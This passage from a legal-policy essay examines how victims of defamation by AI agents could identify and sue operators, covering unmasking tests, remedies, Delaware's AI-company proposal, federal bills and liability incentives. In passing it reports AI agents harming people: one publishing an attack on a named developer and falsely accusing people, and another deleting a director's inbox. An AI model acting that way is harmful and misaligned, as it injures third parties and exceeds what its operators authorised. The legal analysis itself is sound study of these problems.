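In any of these countries, a claim against an agent's operator is of little use if the victim can't identify the operator. The roofer knows whom to sue because the website owner's name is on his site. If the accusation appeared instead on an anonymous agent's own blog, as the attack on Shambaugh did, the roofer would have to identify the person behind the account before the deadline for suing, usually a year or two, and hope that the person could pay.

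### From an account to a name

She should start by saving the post, its web address and date, and any comments that show people read it. If the blog's files are on GitHub, she should also save the change history, which records a name, email address and time for each change. These details are only leads, because whoever makes a change can enter a false name.

The Shamblog describes a more thorough effort to identify the operator. After Shambaugh asked for forensic help, Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh published a fuller set of the data online. The data showed when the agent had worked but not who ran it. Shambaugh also invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. They would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts, which would prove they controlled the account without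 revealing their name.

A lawsuit can force companies to reveal one. In the United States, the roofer can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the companies that may know who he is:

1. The host may have an email address, payment details and the *IP addresses* (numbers that identify internet connections) from which someone logged in.
2. The email, internet or cloud company behind those details may have a customer's name.
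3. The model developer may know who paid for the model, if she can work out which model the agent used.

Section 230 doesn't normally block these subpoenas, because a demand for records doesn't treat the host as a publisher. The federal Stored Communications Act lets email and hosting companies give private litigants a customer's account details, but generally not the contents of messages. The plaintiff would therefore get the operator's name from the companies, then demand the agent's instructions from the operator. It is less clear whether the Act covers the text a model developer holds.

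### Dendrite and Cahill

American courts don't unmask anonymous speakers on request, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and some plaintiffs sue only to find out who criticised them. Two decisions shaped the tests most courts use.

In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that a plaintiff must try to notify the poster, identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to anonymity. Dendrite lost because it lacked adequate evidence that the posts had harmed it.

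In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), an anonymous blogger had accused a Delaware town councillor of "mental deterioration". The Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice requirement and required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, but dropped the separate balancing step. It also excused the councillor from proving actual malice at this stage, because it is hard to prove the state of mind of someone who has not been identified. He still lost, because readers would have taken the posts as opinion. Delaware's test may come up often, since Claims Journal describes the state as a go-to venue for politically charged defamation cases.

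The roofer should pass either test, with her court search and a customer who cancelled as evidence. Shambaugh would have more trouble, because most of the attack on him was opinion.

No American court appears to have applied these tests to an account run by an AI agent, but courts should. Even if software has no right to speak anonymously, the subpoena would expose a human, and an employee who has an agent publish complaints about unsafe working conditions needs anonymity as much as one who types them. The argument for protection is weaker if the operator never chose or read the words, but the court can't know that before it hears from the operator. An exception for agents would also be easy to abuse, because a company could unmask a human critic by claiming that the posts looked AI-generated.

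They would need some adjustment. Because an agent may be answering the account's messages, the host should also send the notice to any separate contact details it has for the customer. The roofer can't be expected to prove how carelessly a stranger supervised software on his own computer. *Cahill* requires only evidence within the plaintiff's control, so she should not have to prove negligence until she has the operator's name.

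English courts can order a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer, under *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974). The section 5 procedure may get the post removed without such an order.

### Where the trail ends

The filing deadline is often the first problem. Suppose the roofer's state gives her a year to sue and she finds the post after seven months. The host takes two months to answer a subpoena, and the email provider takes another two. That leaves her one month, and an objection from the operator could easily take longer than that. Suing a John Doe before the deadline doesn't always preserve her claim. California lets plaintiffs fill in the real name later, but most federal appeals courts don't let a plaintiff add a defendant after the deadline merely because she hadn't known who he was.

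Companies also delete their logs. Some model developers keep the text that passes through their paid interfaces for only about 30 days, and some customers arrange for the developer to keep none. After seven months, the roofer might find that the developer no longer had a record of the request that produced the accusation.

MJ Rathbun's operator split the agent's work among several providers. A victim would have to subpoena each one, and none could easily find the right customer without an account name. A provider could search all its customers' text for the roofer's name, but a judge might well refuse to order such a broad search of strangers' conversations.

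If the operator runs an open model at home, the victim has to rely on the host's records, since even a self-hosted agent needs an account or a web address to publish. Those records may not identify the operator if he hid his connection and the agent registered its own email address.

If the operator lives abroad, an American host can still hand over his login records, but the roofer may need a foreign court to make the internet provider identify him, and another order to collect any money. Victims outside the United States may struggle to enforce a judgment against an American operator. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. An English claimant who won without proving fault might therefore collect nothing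 from an operator in Ohio.

### Damages, corrections and removal

If the roofer finds the operator and wins, she can recover damages for her lost contracts and other harm. If the operator ignores the lawsuit, she can ask for a default judgment, though she may still have to prove how much she lost.

She may care more about getting the post removed. American courts traditionally refused to issue injunctions against libel, and an order before trial is still likely to violate the First Amendment. But many courts now allow a narrow order after a statement has been found false in court. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), California's highest court allowed an order against repeating statements that a trial had shown to be defamatory. An agent's operator could comply with such an order by making the software hold back any draft that contains the roofer's name.

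American courts rarely order defendants to retract or apologise, so a correction usually comes through a settlement. But German courts can order a defendant to retract a false statement of fact.

The host doesn't have to obey an order against the operator. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge also ordered Yelp to delete them. California's highest court held that Section 230 barred the order against Yelp. But many hosts voluntarily remove a post once a court has found it false, so a judgment can be worth having even if the operator has no money. In England, section 13 of the Defamation Act 2013 lets the court order a website to remove a statement after the claimant wins.

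### An operator who cannot pay

Suppose a jury awards the roofer $80,000 against a hobbyist with an old car and $2,000 in the bank. Unless he has insurance that covers the claim, she may have to collect the money from his wages over many years, which some states barely allow. A lawyer who works for a percentage of the award will probably consider this before taking the case.

The operator could also declare bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law doesn't cancel debts for "willful and malicious injury", but in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) the Supreme Court limited that exception to people who intended the injury itself. An operator who ordered a false accusation to ruin the roofer would probably still owe her the money, but one who carelessly let his agent post claims he hadn't read could probably have the debt cancelled.

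### Delaware's artificial intelligence companies

Delaware has proposed testing a new legal entity, the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC), which an AI agent would manage day to day. The AIC would give some victims an identifiable defendant with money. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's private partners. They argue that the AIC creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

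*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna hires staff, sets prices and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. Suppose an AIC ran a similar shop, and its agent falsely wrote that a neighbouring shopkeeper sold stolen goods.

He would know whom to sue because the draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires the company's public filing to name its single owner, called the *member*, and a registered agent with a staffed Delaware office to receive legal papers. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep the business's records for at least two years after its participation ends. The company must also hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State would set.

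The draft could also help him prove fault. It presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. If these rules apply to libel, they would partly solve the problem of proving fault when no human knows what an agent wrote. They would help a public figure less, because a state can't relax the actual malice rule.

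The main disadvantage for the shopkeeper is the liability shield. If the company had enough capital when the agent wrote the post, the member wouldn't be liable for it merely as the agent's principal. Exceptions include fraud and business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft also leaves people liable for their own conduct, so the shopkeeper could still argue that the member had carelessly let the agent publish posts without review.

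It is less clear what happens if he wins $300,000 and the company has $50,000. The member must add money whenever the company's capital falls too low, and creditors can enforce that duty. A $300,000 judgment would leave the company far short, so he could demand that the member make up the difference. But another provision says the member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Legislators would need to resolve this conflict, because it determines whether the required capital is, in practice, a cap on what victims can collect.

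The plan would do little about anonymous agents, because someone like MJ Rathbun's operator would have no reason to apply. Only organisations formed in Delaware could apply, and a committee would have to approve them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a lawful home, autonomous businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure. That may be true of firms that want contracts and bank accounts.

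The proposal has also attracted criticism. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that it was written by the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and that the bill would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The shopkeeper would have to get those records from the company through his lawsuit.

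### The AI AGENT Act

The proposed federal AI AGENT Act would make it easier to identify some agents that were never part of a company. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was before the Senate Commerce Committee, and no vote appears to have followed.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is mainly about competition. It would make large platforms give people's chosen agents the same access as the people themselves, including for managing what they post. In exchange, the June draft would require anyone who provides an agent, or runs one only for themselves, to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The draft also calls for technical standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for creating auditable records of its actions.

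If the roofer's accuser had posted through such a system, the platform could have linked the post to a registration. But the draft has several gaps for someone in her position:

- It covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so an agent's own blog would fall outside it.
- The agent must keep records of its actions for its user, who can have them deleted. The roofer has no right to see them.
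- Users, platforms and agents can complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't mention strangers whom an agent has harmed.
- The FTC may let providers register by vouching for themselves, which wouldn't stop someone from giving a false name.

Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. It also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent does something its user never authorised.

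Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready, because nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. The lack of such records is a serious problem for proving fault but a smaller one for identifying the operator, since the roofer only needs a record of which customer's agent made the post.

IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill for standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. The standards wouldn't cover an agent on a hobbyist's computer. In Europe, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, but an agent that blogs about roofers is unlikely to count as high-risk.

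### Privacy and traceable agents

A register of everyone who runs an agent would also help people who want to punish critics. Goodman notes that the president can now fire FTC commissioners, after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and suggests that the registration requirement may assume the FTC is more independent than it is. Detailed logs could also reveal a user's purchases, messages and health worries. Letting users delete the logs would protect their privacy, but would also let an operator erase evidence before a victim complained. A court can penalise an operator who destroys evidence when he already expects a lawsuit.

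A less intrusive system would give each agent a publicly visible code, while the host or an independent body keeps the operator's name. A victim could get the name only through a court order under a test like *Dendrite* or *Cahill*. The register could still leak, but it would let operators stay anonymous in public.

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and said platforms should have to enforce them. He noted that AI companies' safeguards don't help with open models on personal computers, which makes platforms the more practical place to check. But an operator can avoid a rule for agents by telling the platform that a human runs the account. To prevent this, the platform might have to verify every customer's identity, including people who have never used an agent and have good reasons to stay anonymous.

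## Which precautions the law rewards

An operator has little financial reason to be careful if nobody can trace it or it has no money to lose. Economists who study liability treat this as a problem of incentives. A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, but people tend to pay for it only if they expect to bear that harm themselves.

Courts can use the *Carroll Towing* formula to decide whether a precaution was worthwhile. The formula does not account for whether the operator expected to pay, which also depends on whether victims find the post, identify the operator, win and collect.

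### The cost of reading a draft

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one post in 2,000 on the home repair website libels someone, and each libel does $20,000 of harm. Reading a draft costs the owner $2 of his time, and reading every draft cuts the rate to one post in 20,000.

Review lowers the expected harm per post from $10 ($20,000 ÷ 2,000) to $1 ($20,000 ÷ 20,000). It prevents $9 of harm for $2, so the owner ought to do it.

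But suppose only one libel in ten leads to a payment. The owner then saves $0.90 a post by spending $2, and if he cared only about money he would skip the review. If *p* is the share of libels he has to pay for, review is worth his while when

*p* × $9 > $2

which means when *p* is above about 22%.

That figure assumes he also pays for the libels he misses after reading the drafts carefully. Under a negligence rule he normally wouldn't, so review would save him the full $10 and the threshold would fall to 20%. His own legal costs also make review more worthwhile, since he may have to pay a lawyer even if he wins. Review is less worthwhile if he has few assets. If he owns only $2,000, a libel can't cost him more than that, and review saves him $0.90 a post even if every victim sues and wins.

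The owner could get more for his money by reading only the drafts that name someone. Suppose these are a fifth of the posts and contain all the libels. The chance of a libel in each is then one in 400, and review cuts it to one in 4,000. That prevents an average of $45 of harm per draft for the same $2. Even if only one libel in ten leads to a payment, reading the draft saves him $4.50 on average, which is more than the $2 it costs. A rule that he should read posts about named people might therefore work even if a rule that he should read everything had no effect on him.

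### How American law treats each precaution

| Precaution | Operator | Model or framework developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of posts about named people | Rewarded if the victim is a private figure; risky in some public-figure cases | Weakly rewarded, through design claims | Ignored |
| Source checks | Rewarded as evidence of care | Rewarded as evidence of care | Ignored |
| Blocking a claim after notice | Rewarded | Rewarded if the developer counts as a publisher | Ignored |
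| Labels and warnings | Weakly rewarded; a frank label may count against him | Rewarded for warnings that readers see | Ignored |
| Logs | Help a careful operator and hurt a careless one | Mostly ignored | Mostly ignored |
| Removing the post | Weakly rewarded | Usually not possible | Ignored, though Section 230 protects removal in good faith |

*Human approval* carries a limited risk. An operator who doubts a false accusation against a senator but publishes it anyway risks liability, because his doubt can establish actual malice. He avoids that risk if he deletes the accusation. An operator who approves drafts in a hurry may also have to explain to a jury what he thought of one of them.

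Approving an agent's actions could take less work. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Desai and Riedl that an agent should tell its user what it plans to do before it acts. An operator could read "publish a post saying this roofer has a fraud conviction" in a few seconds and know which draft to check, though he still wouldn't know whether the accusation was true.

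*Source checks* by software cost so little that even weak enforcement may be enough to persuade an agent's owner to use them. Suppose automatically comparing a draft with its sources costs five cents and halves the chance of a libel, preventing $5 of harm per post on average. If one libel in ten leads to a payment, the check saves the owner 50 cents per post. The owner's main reason to skip it would be the trouble of setting it up, so it matters whether the framework developer includes it by default.

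Developers could go further by building agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their users' goals. The Regulatory Review also summarises work by Cullen O'Keefe and others on these "Law-Following AIs". Such an agent might decline to publish an accusation of crime that it couldn't support. But it would need to get the facts right as well as the law, and a model that has invented a conviction may later treat it as fact.

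The law gives an operator a strong reason to *block a claim after notice*, especially if the complaint includes a document. In *Collins v. Waters* (2023), a candidate for Congress had shown his opponent an official record that contradicted her claim that he had been dishonourably discharged. She kept making the claim without checking whether the document was genuine. A California appeals court held that this could support a finding of actual malice. An operator who received the roofer's court search and let his agent repeat the accusation would be taking a similar risk.

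Companies now have only a weak incentive to label AI-generated content, but Congress may require them to do so. The AI Labeling Act, a Senate bill, would require the companies behind generative AI systems to label certain content and attach a machine-readable disclosure. Readers would then know that software produced the content, but the companies would have no added reason to make it accurate.

The law gives careless operators a perverse incentive not to keep logs. If an operator knows that his agent posts drafts he hasn't read, a log would mostly help the people suing him, and the penalties for destroying evidence usually don't apply when the software never recorded anything. A careful operator would want a log to show what he checked and that he approved the draft. If logging were standard, a jury might reasonably ask why a defendant had turned it off.

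American hosts, unlike those in the EU, have no legal reason to remove the post about the roofer after a complaint. They delete many posts for other reasons, such as keeping users and advertisers.

### The advantages of not looking

Critics say that fault rules reward people for not finding out what their software does. This is largely right where the plaintiff must prove actual malice. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientists Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto, warns that a rule requiring recklessness or more could lead developers to avoid investigating what their models output or why. Courts can limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they generally look for wilful blindness about a particular claim. The criticism is mostly wrong when the victim is a private figure, because a court can treat an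 operator's failure to read a draft as negligence.

Even under a negligence rule, developers may have reason to avoid testing their models. Suppose a company tests its model and finds that it invents a conviction for one tradesperson in 500. If the company releases the model anyway, the roofer's lawyer can show the jury those results. If the company had never run the test, the lawyer could argue that failing to test was careless, but would have to work out what a test would have found.

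Ramakrishnan, who otherwise defends negligence liability, considers this a serious flaw in using lawsuits to govern AI. The threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find, although society relies on them to do both. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation before release, with a government body or neutral experts checking the developers' work.

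The problem is probably smaller for libel than for more technical dangers. Anyone can ask a model about a hundred local roofers and compare the answers with public records, so outsiders can discover much of what a developer prefers not to know. But they can't see how often the model makes false claims in private use, or which safeguards the developer considered and rejected.

### Safety training as evidence against a developer

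*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* also argues that the law could penalise developers for making models safer. Its main example is *human feedback*, training in which people write or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they prefer. This can make a model less likely to accuse people falsely, but the paper finds two ways it could hurt the developer in court.

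Section 230 may discourage some precautions. A system that copies passages from other people's websites may be immune even if the passages are terrible. If the developer instead trains the system to write its own, more careful text, the immunity may disappear because the text looks more like the developer's creation. As Henderson and colleagues put it, companies "that put their head in the sand may be immune". Copyright law makes the choice between copying and rewriting harder, because a system that relies heavily on particular sources may have a weaker fair-use defence.

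Such corrections can also help a plaintiff prove fault. A company that hires people to correct false accusations has shown that it knew its model made them. A plaintiff could use the corrections as evidence of the company's state of mind, even though they reduced the number of victims.

The proposed remedy relies on section 230(c)(2), which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. Henderson and colleagues argue that courts should read it broadly, so that a developer's attempts to remove false speech don't increase its liability. But they doubt that courts would extend it to every generative model, and the provision fits awkwardly with text that the developer's own model wrote.

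Later events have weakened the argument about immunity. A developer whose model invents a conviction has a weak claim to Section 230 protection whether or not it trained the model with human feedback, so it has little immunity to lose. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which came two years after the paper, OpenAI's work on reducing errors helped it defeat the negligence claim. The argument about fault still matters in public-figure cases, though a developer's general knowledge that its model makes mistakes is unlikely to prove actual malice about one sentence. Safety training probably helps developers legally more than it hurts them, but they may be wise to worry about what their employees write down.

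### Cheap warnings and first victims

Another criticism is that a company can protect itself with a disclaimer instead of improving its product. Adding a disclaimer costs almost nothing, while training a model to make fewer false accusations is expensive. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect some developers to invest in boilerplate warnings, even under a negligence rule.

According to the paper, however, such warnings probably should not work often. A disclaimer matters only if it makes the user understand that the output may be untrue, and many users ignore disclaimers. Despite ChatGPT's warnings, lawyers have relied on court cases it invented, and a judge penalised them. ChatGPT's app store listing also promised "Instant Answers", which does little to make users doubt the output. As models improve, the remaining mistakes will surprise people more.

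*Walters* shows that warnings can still be a valuable defence for a chatbot's maker. When an agent publishes the output, the developer's warning mainly shifts blame to the operator. That is sensible if the operator can easily check the output, but less so if the developer advertises an agent that needs no supervision and then requires supervision in the small print.

A third criticism is that rules based on notice, such as Volokh's proposal, do nothing in their pure form to protect the first victim. If the website owner can't be liable until someone complains, reading the draft about the roofer before publication doesn't reduce his liability, however likely she is to sue.

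This criticism is correct about a rule based only on notice, but few people propose one, and the negligence claims that Volokh would also allow can cover a first accusation. The gap in protection is largest for a public figure whom the agent attacks once, before anyone has complained about the agent.

### Lost criticism and deleted posts

Stronger liability would prevent some false accusations, but it would also suppress true ones. Suppose another roofer does have a recent fraud conviction. A homeowner would benefit from knowing this, but the developer gains almost nothing if its model mentions the conviction and could face a lawsuit if the model gets the details wrong. If the model omits the conviction and the homeowner loses $15,000, he probably has no claim against the developer.

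Henderson and colleagues fear that developers would respond by building models that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. Such models could conceal a sexual predator's history, or an AI history tutor might avoid discussing the crimes of real politicians. False praise can also be dangerous. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a school administrator's former employers had recommended him without mentioning what they knew about him, and a student later alleged that he sexually assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue those employers.

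Hosts have even less reason to defend a true post. In another invented example, a blogging service earns five cents from a post before it receives a complaint. Its moderator thinks the post is 95% likely to be true. If the service could owe $20,000 for leaving up a false post, keeping this one would cost it an expected $1,000. Even if only one victim in ten would sue successfully, the expected cost would be $100, far more than the post has earned, so the service deletes it.

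A negligence rule reduces this problem because a court can decide that a reasonable host would have left the post up. But the host would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument, while deleting the post is free. *Zeran v. America Online* was right about the incentive to delete, whether or not complete immunity was the best answer to it.

### The case for developer and operator liability

Liability should be kept despite the risk of over-blocking, but it needs careful design. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch uses law and economics to argue that both developers and operators should be liable in tort for harm. The article finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products, so existing rules need only targeted changes to account for its complexity, opacity and benefits to third parties.

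Benefits to third parties matter in the roofer's case. A reader who learns about a dishonest builder from a free blog pays neither the operator nor the developer. If those two must pay damages for every mistake but receive little of the benefit to readers, they may publish too little. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence law can take such benefits into account.

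Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make a developer liable without proof of carelessness. This might help someone if the data had merged two people with the same name into one record. It would help the roofer less, because a model can invent a conviction even when its training data is accurate. Proving the source of the error would be difficult, though Herbosch points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment.

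The economic case for making operators liable is simpler. The website owner can read the draft, and he knows better than the developer why his agent is writing about local tradespeople. Developers are better placed to take precautions that they can build once and supply to everyone, such as an automatic source check. If only one of them were liable, the other would therefore have no reason to take some precautions that it could take easily.

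These predictions have little evidence behind them. No published study appears to have measured whether the threat of a libel suit changes how people run AI agents, and courts have decided too few cases for anyone to compare operators' behaviour before and after a ruling. Copyright provides some indirect evidence, because American hosts have a strong incentive to remove material after a copyright complaint. In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter studied almost 900 copyright notices and found that nearly a third raised an obvious question for a court, such as a clear fair-use defence. Libel complaints might be even less reliable, since a host often can't tell from a post whether it is true.

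### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance could make operators more careful as well as pay their victims. An insurer might charge the website owner less if his agent can't publish posts about named people without approval. It could also refuse to cover him unless he keeps logs.

Ordinary insurance policies often won't cover defamation by an AI agent. An American business's general liability policy normally covers libel as part of "personal and advertising injury". But since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. One of them applies only to personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several types of professional and management policies. It is unclear how many customers' policies now contain such exclusions. A hobbyist may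 have no libel cover at all, because standard home insurance usually leaves it out unless the customer buys an addition.

An insurance exclusion gives a wealthy operator more reason to be careful, since he must pay for any libel himself. It does little to change the behaviour of an operator with no assets, and it leaves his victim with nobody to collect from.

Insurers may want more data before they replace exclusions with discounts. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the industry hasn't settled how to price or underwrite these risks. An agent's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, and its records may not explain what it did. Li doesn't discuss libel, but describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and imagines one agent that leaks passwords and another that sends a settlement offer to the wrong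 person.

Even a perfect insurer wouldn't solve the problem of victims who never collect. In the website owner's case, if one libel in ten leads to a payment, the insurer saves only $0.90 a post when the owner reads the drafts. It won't offer a discount larger than that, so he still has no financial reason to spend $2 a post on reading them. Insurance works better when victims can sue but the operator has no money. If every victim collected through the insurer, the owner's reading would save the insurer $9 a post, and it could offer him a discount of more than $2.

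### Strict liability and safe harbours

Legislators could make operators strictly liable, so that the roofer wouldn't have to prove the website owner was careless. Strict liability wouldn't make him read drafts if she still couldn't find him or collect from him. But if it made cases easier to win, and the share of libels leading to a payment rose from 10% to 30%, he would have a reason to review drafts, because doing so would save him $2.70 a post.

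Strict liability would also affect how much his agent publishes. After he reads the drafts, each post still carries $1 of expected harm, and a careful operator doesn't pay for that harm under a negligence rule. If he had to pay for it, he might drop posts worth very little to him. Some of those would be pointless, but others might be useful to readers. In the United States, strict liability would also conflict with *Gertz*, which requires some fault, at least for statements on public matters.

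Under a *safe harbour*, a defendant who follows specified safeguards isn't liable. Henderson and colleagues propose one for developers. Regardless of its state of mind, a developer would be liable for false speech only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce the risk. These might include human feedback and a rule against using purely generative tools to report what is on the internet. A similar rule for operators might require approval of posts about named people, a log, and an address where complaints reach a human.

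With a safe harbour, a developer would know in advance which precautions protect it. The main danger is that developers take only the listed precautions, even when a better one becomes available. A safe harbour also gives little incentive to someone who doesn't fear liability. If the website owner expects to pay for one libel in ten, complete immunity is worth only $1 a post to him, so he still won't spend $2 to get it. No statute could remove the actual malice requirement in public-figure cases.

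The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, would give some developers immunity if they met certain conditions. It focuses on AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients, so it would probably not apply to the home repair website.

Other proposals would attach conditions to Section 230. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes an article by Louis Shaheen, who thinks the statute's wording protects generative AI platforms but that they should have to take preventive measures to qualify for that protection. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute suggested making immunity depend on following privacy, transparency and interoperability rules, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety*. Shaheen's condition relates more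 directly to libel, since a host could meet Johnson's conditions and still ignore the roofer's complaint.

### Removal after notice

Congress could instead require hosts to act on complaints. Henderson and colleagues note that this works poorly for chatbots, which produce a new answer each time and so leave nothing to take down. Removal works much better for an agent's blog post because the post stays in one place.

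The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms, within 48 hours of a notice, to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. A moderator can often recognise such an image on sight, but can't tell from the post whether the roofer has a conviction. A 48-hour rule for libel would probably lead hosts to delete almost everything people complained about.

The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill on digital copies of people's voices and appearance, has a better model for disputed claims. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) reports that the bill lets the person who posted the material object and penalizes false or deceptive notices. A libel version could also require the complainant to attach evidence. This would give the roofer a quick remedy while making it riskier for a real fraudster to have an accurate post removed. An identifiable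 person, not the agent, would have to make the objection.

### Bills to repeal Section 230

Several members of Congress have proposed ending the hosts' immunity altogether. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin with eight others, would repeal Section 230. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) says the repeal would take effect two years after enactment and let people harmed online sue the companies. A House bill from Harriet Hageman would end the immunity after 31 December 2026, but as of April 2026, Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to committee in December 2025.

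Some supporters see repeal as a way to force a compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117* (2026), an analysis of a state resolution urging Congress to pass the Senate bill, describes the two-year delay as a deadline that would bring technology companies into negotiations over reform.

If the negotiations failed, hosts would fall back on older law, including *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a court penalized a service for moderating. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court had treated a service that didn't screen its content like a newsstand rather than a publisher. A host might decide it was safer not to moderate until someone complained, and then to delete whatever the complaint mentioned. The Washington Times (2026) reports that experts have warned that platforms would either censor too much or stop moderating.

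At the March hearing, senators seemed sceptical of full repeal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). That spring, Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the Graham and Durbin bill hadn't reached the Senate floor.

A narrower change would deny immunity only for text that a company's own AI generates. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act proposed this in 2023 but did not pass. It would have clarified that immunity does not cover AI search summaries and chatbot answers, without giving the blogging service any new reason to delete its customers' posts. It would have done little about an agent's post on someone else's platform, unless the roofer sued the model developer.

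### Federal liability bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against developers for carelessly designed or defective AI. It could help the roofer more than existing product liability law does because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". She would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, instead of the year or two that libel law often allows. A jury could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, and developers couldn't unreasonably limit their liability through contracts with operators.

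The bill would do much less to make operators careful. It calls them *deployers* and makes them liable mainly if they substantially modify the AI or intentionally misuse it. Publishing a blog with software built for that purpose is neither, so the court would have to dismiss the website owner from the case if the developer were also a party and could pay. The same might be true of MJ Rathbun's operator, since OpenClaw's developers expect users to write personality files, and the bill doesn't count changes that a developer could reasonably anticipate as substantial modifications. An ordinary state libel suit against either operator could probably continue, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

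If a developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator would have to cover the developer's liability. That would give operators a reason to choose a model from a solvent company that victims can sue in the United States. This incentive is useful, but it is different from an incentive to read drafts.

The bill may not cover libel, despite its definition of harm. Its findings say that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", and a developer would argue that a blog post is expressive speech. The bill would also hold developers liable for some defects even if they took every possible care, which would raise the same constitutional objection as strict liability for operators.

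Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act combines both approaches. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that it would repeal Section 230 after two years, and Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) describes a duty on AI developers to prevent harm to users. The roofer doesn't use the website owner's agent, so a duty limited to users wouldn't protect her.

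*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a different draft in September, which would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Its effect on the roofer would depend on whether she could sue for a breach of that duty, and on whether the override removed state rules such as California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI. In October, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

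None of these liability or Section 230 proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 3 August, Steptoe listed the AI LEAD Act, the RISE Act, the NO FAKES Act, the AI Labeling Act and the AI AGENT Act as introduced but not voted on in either chamber. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

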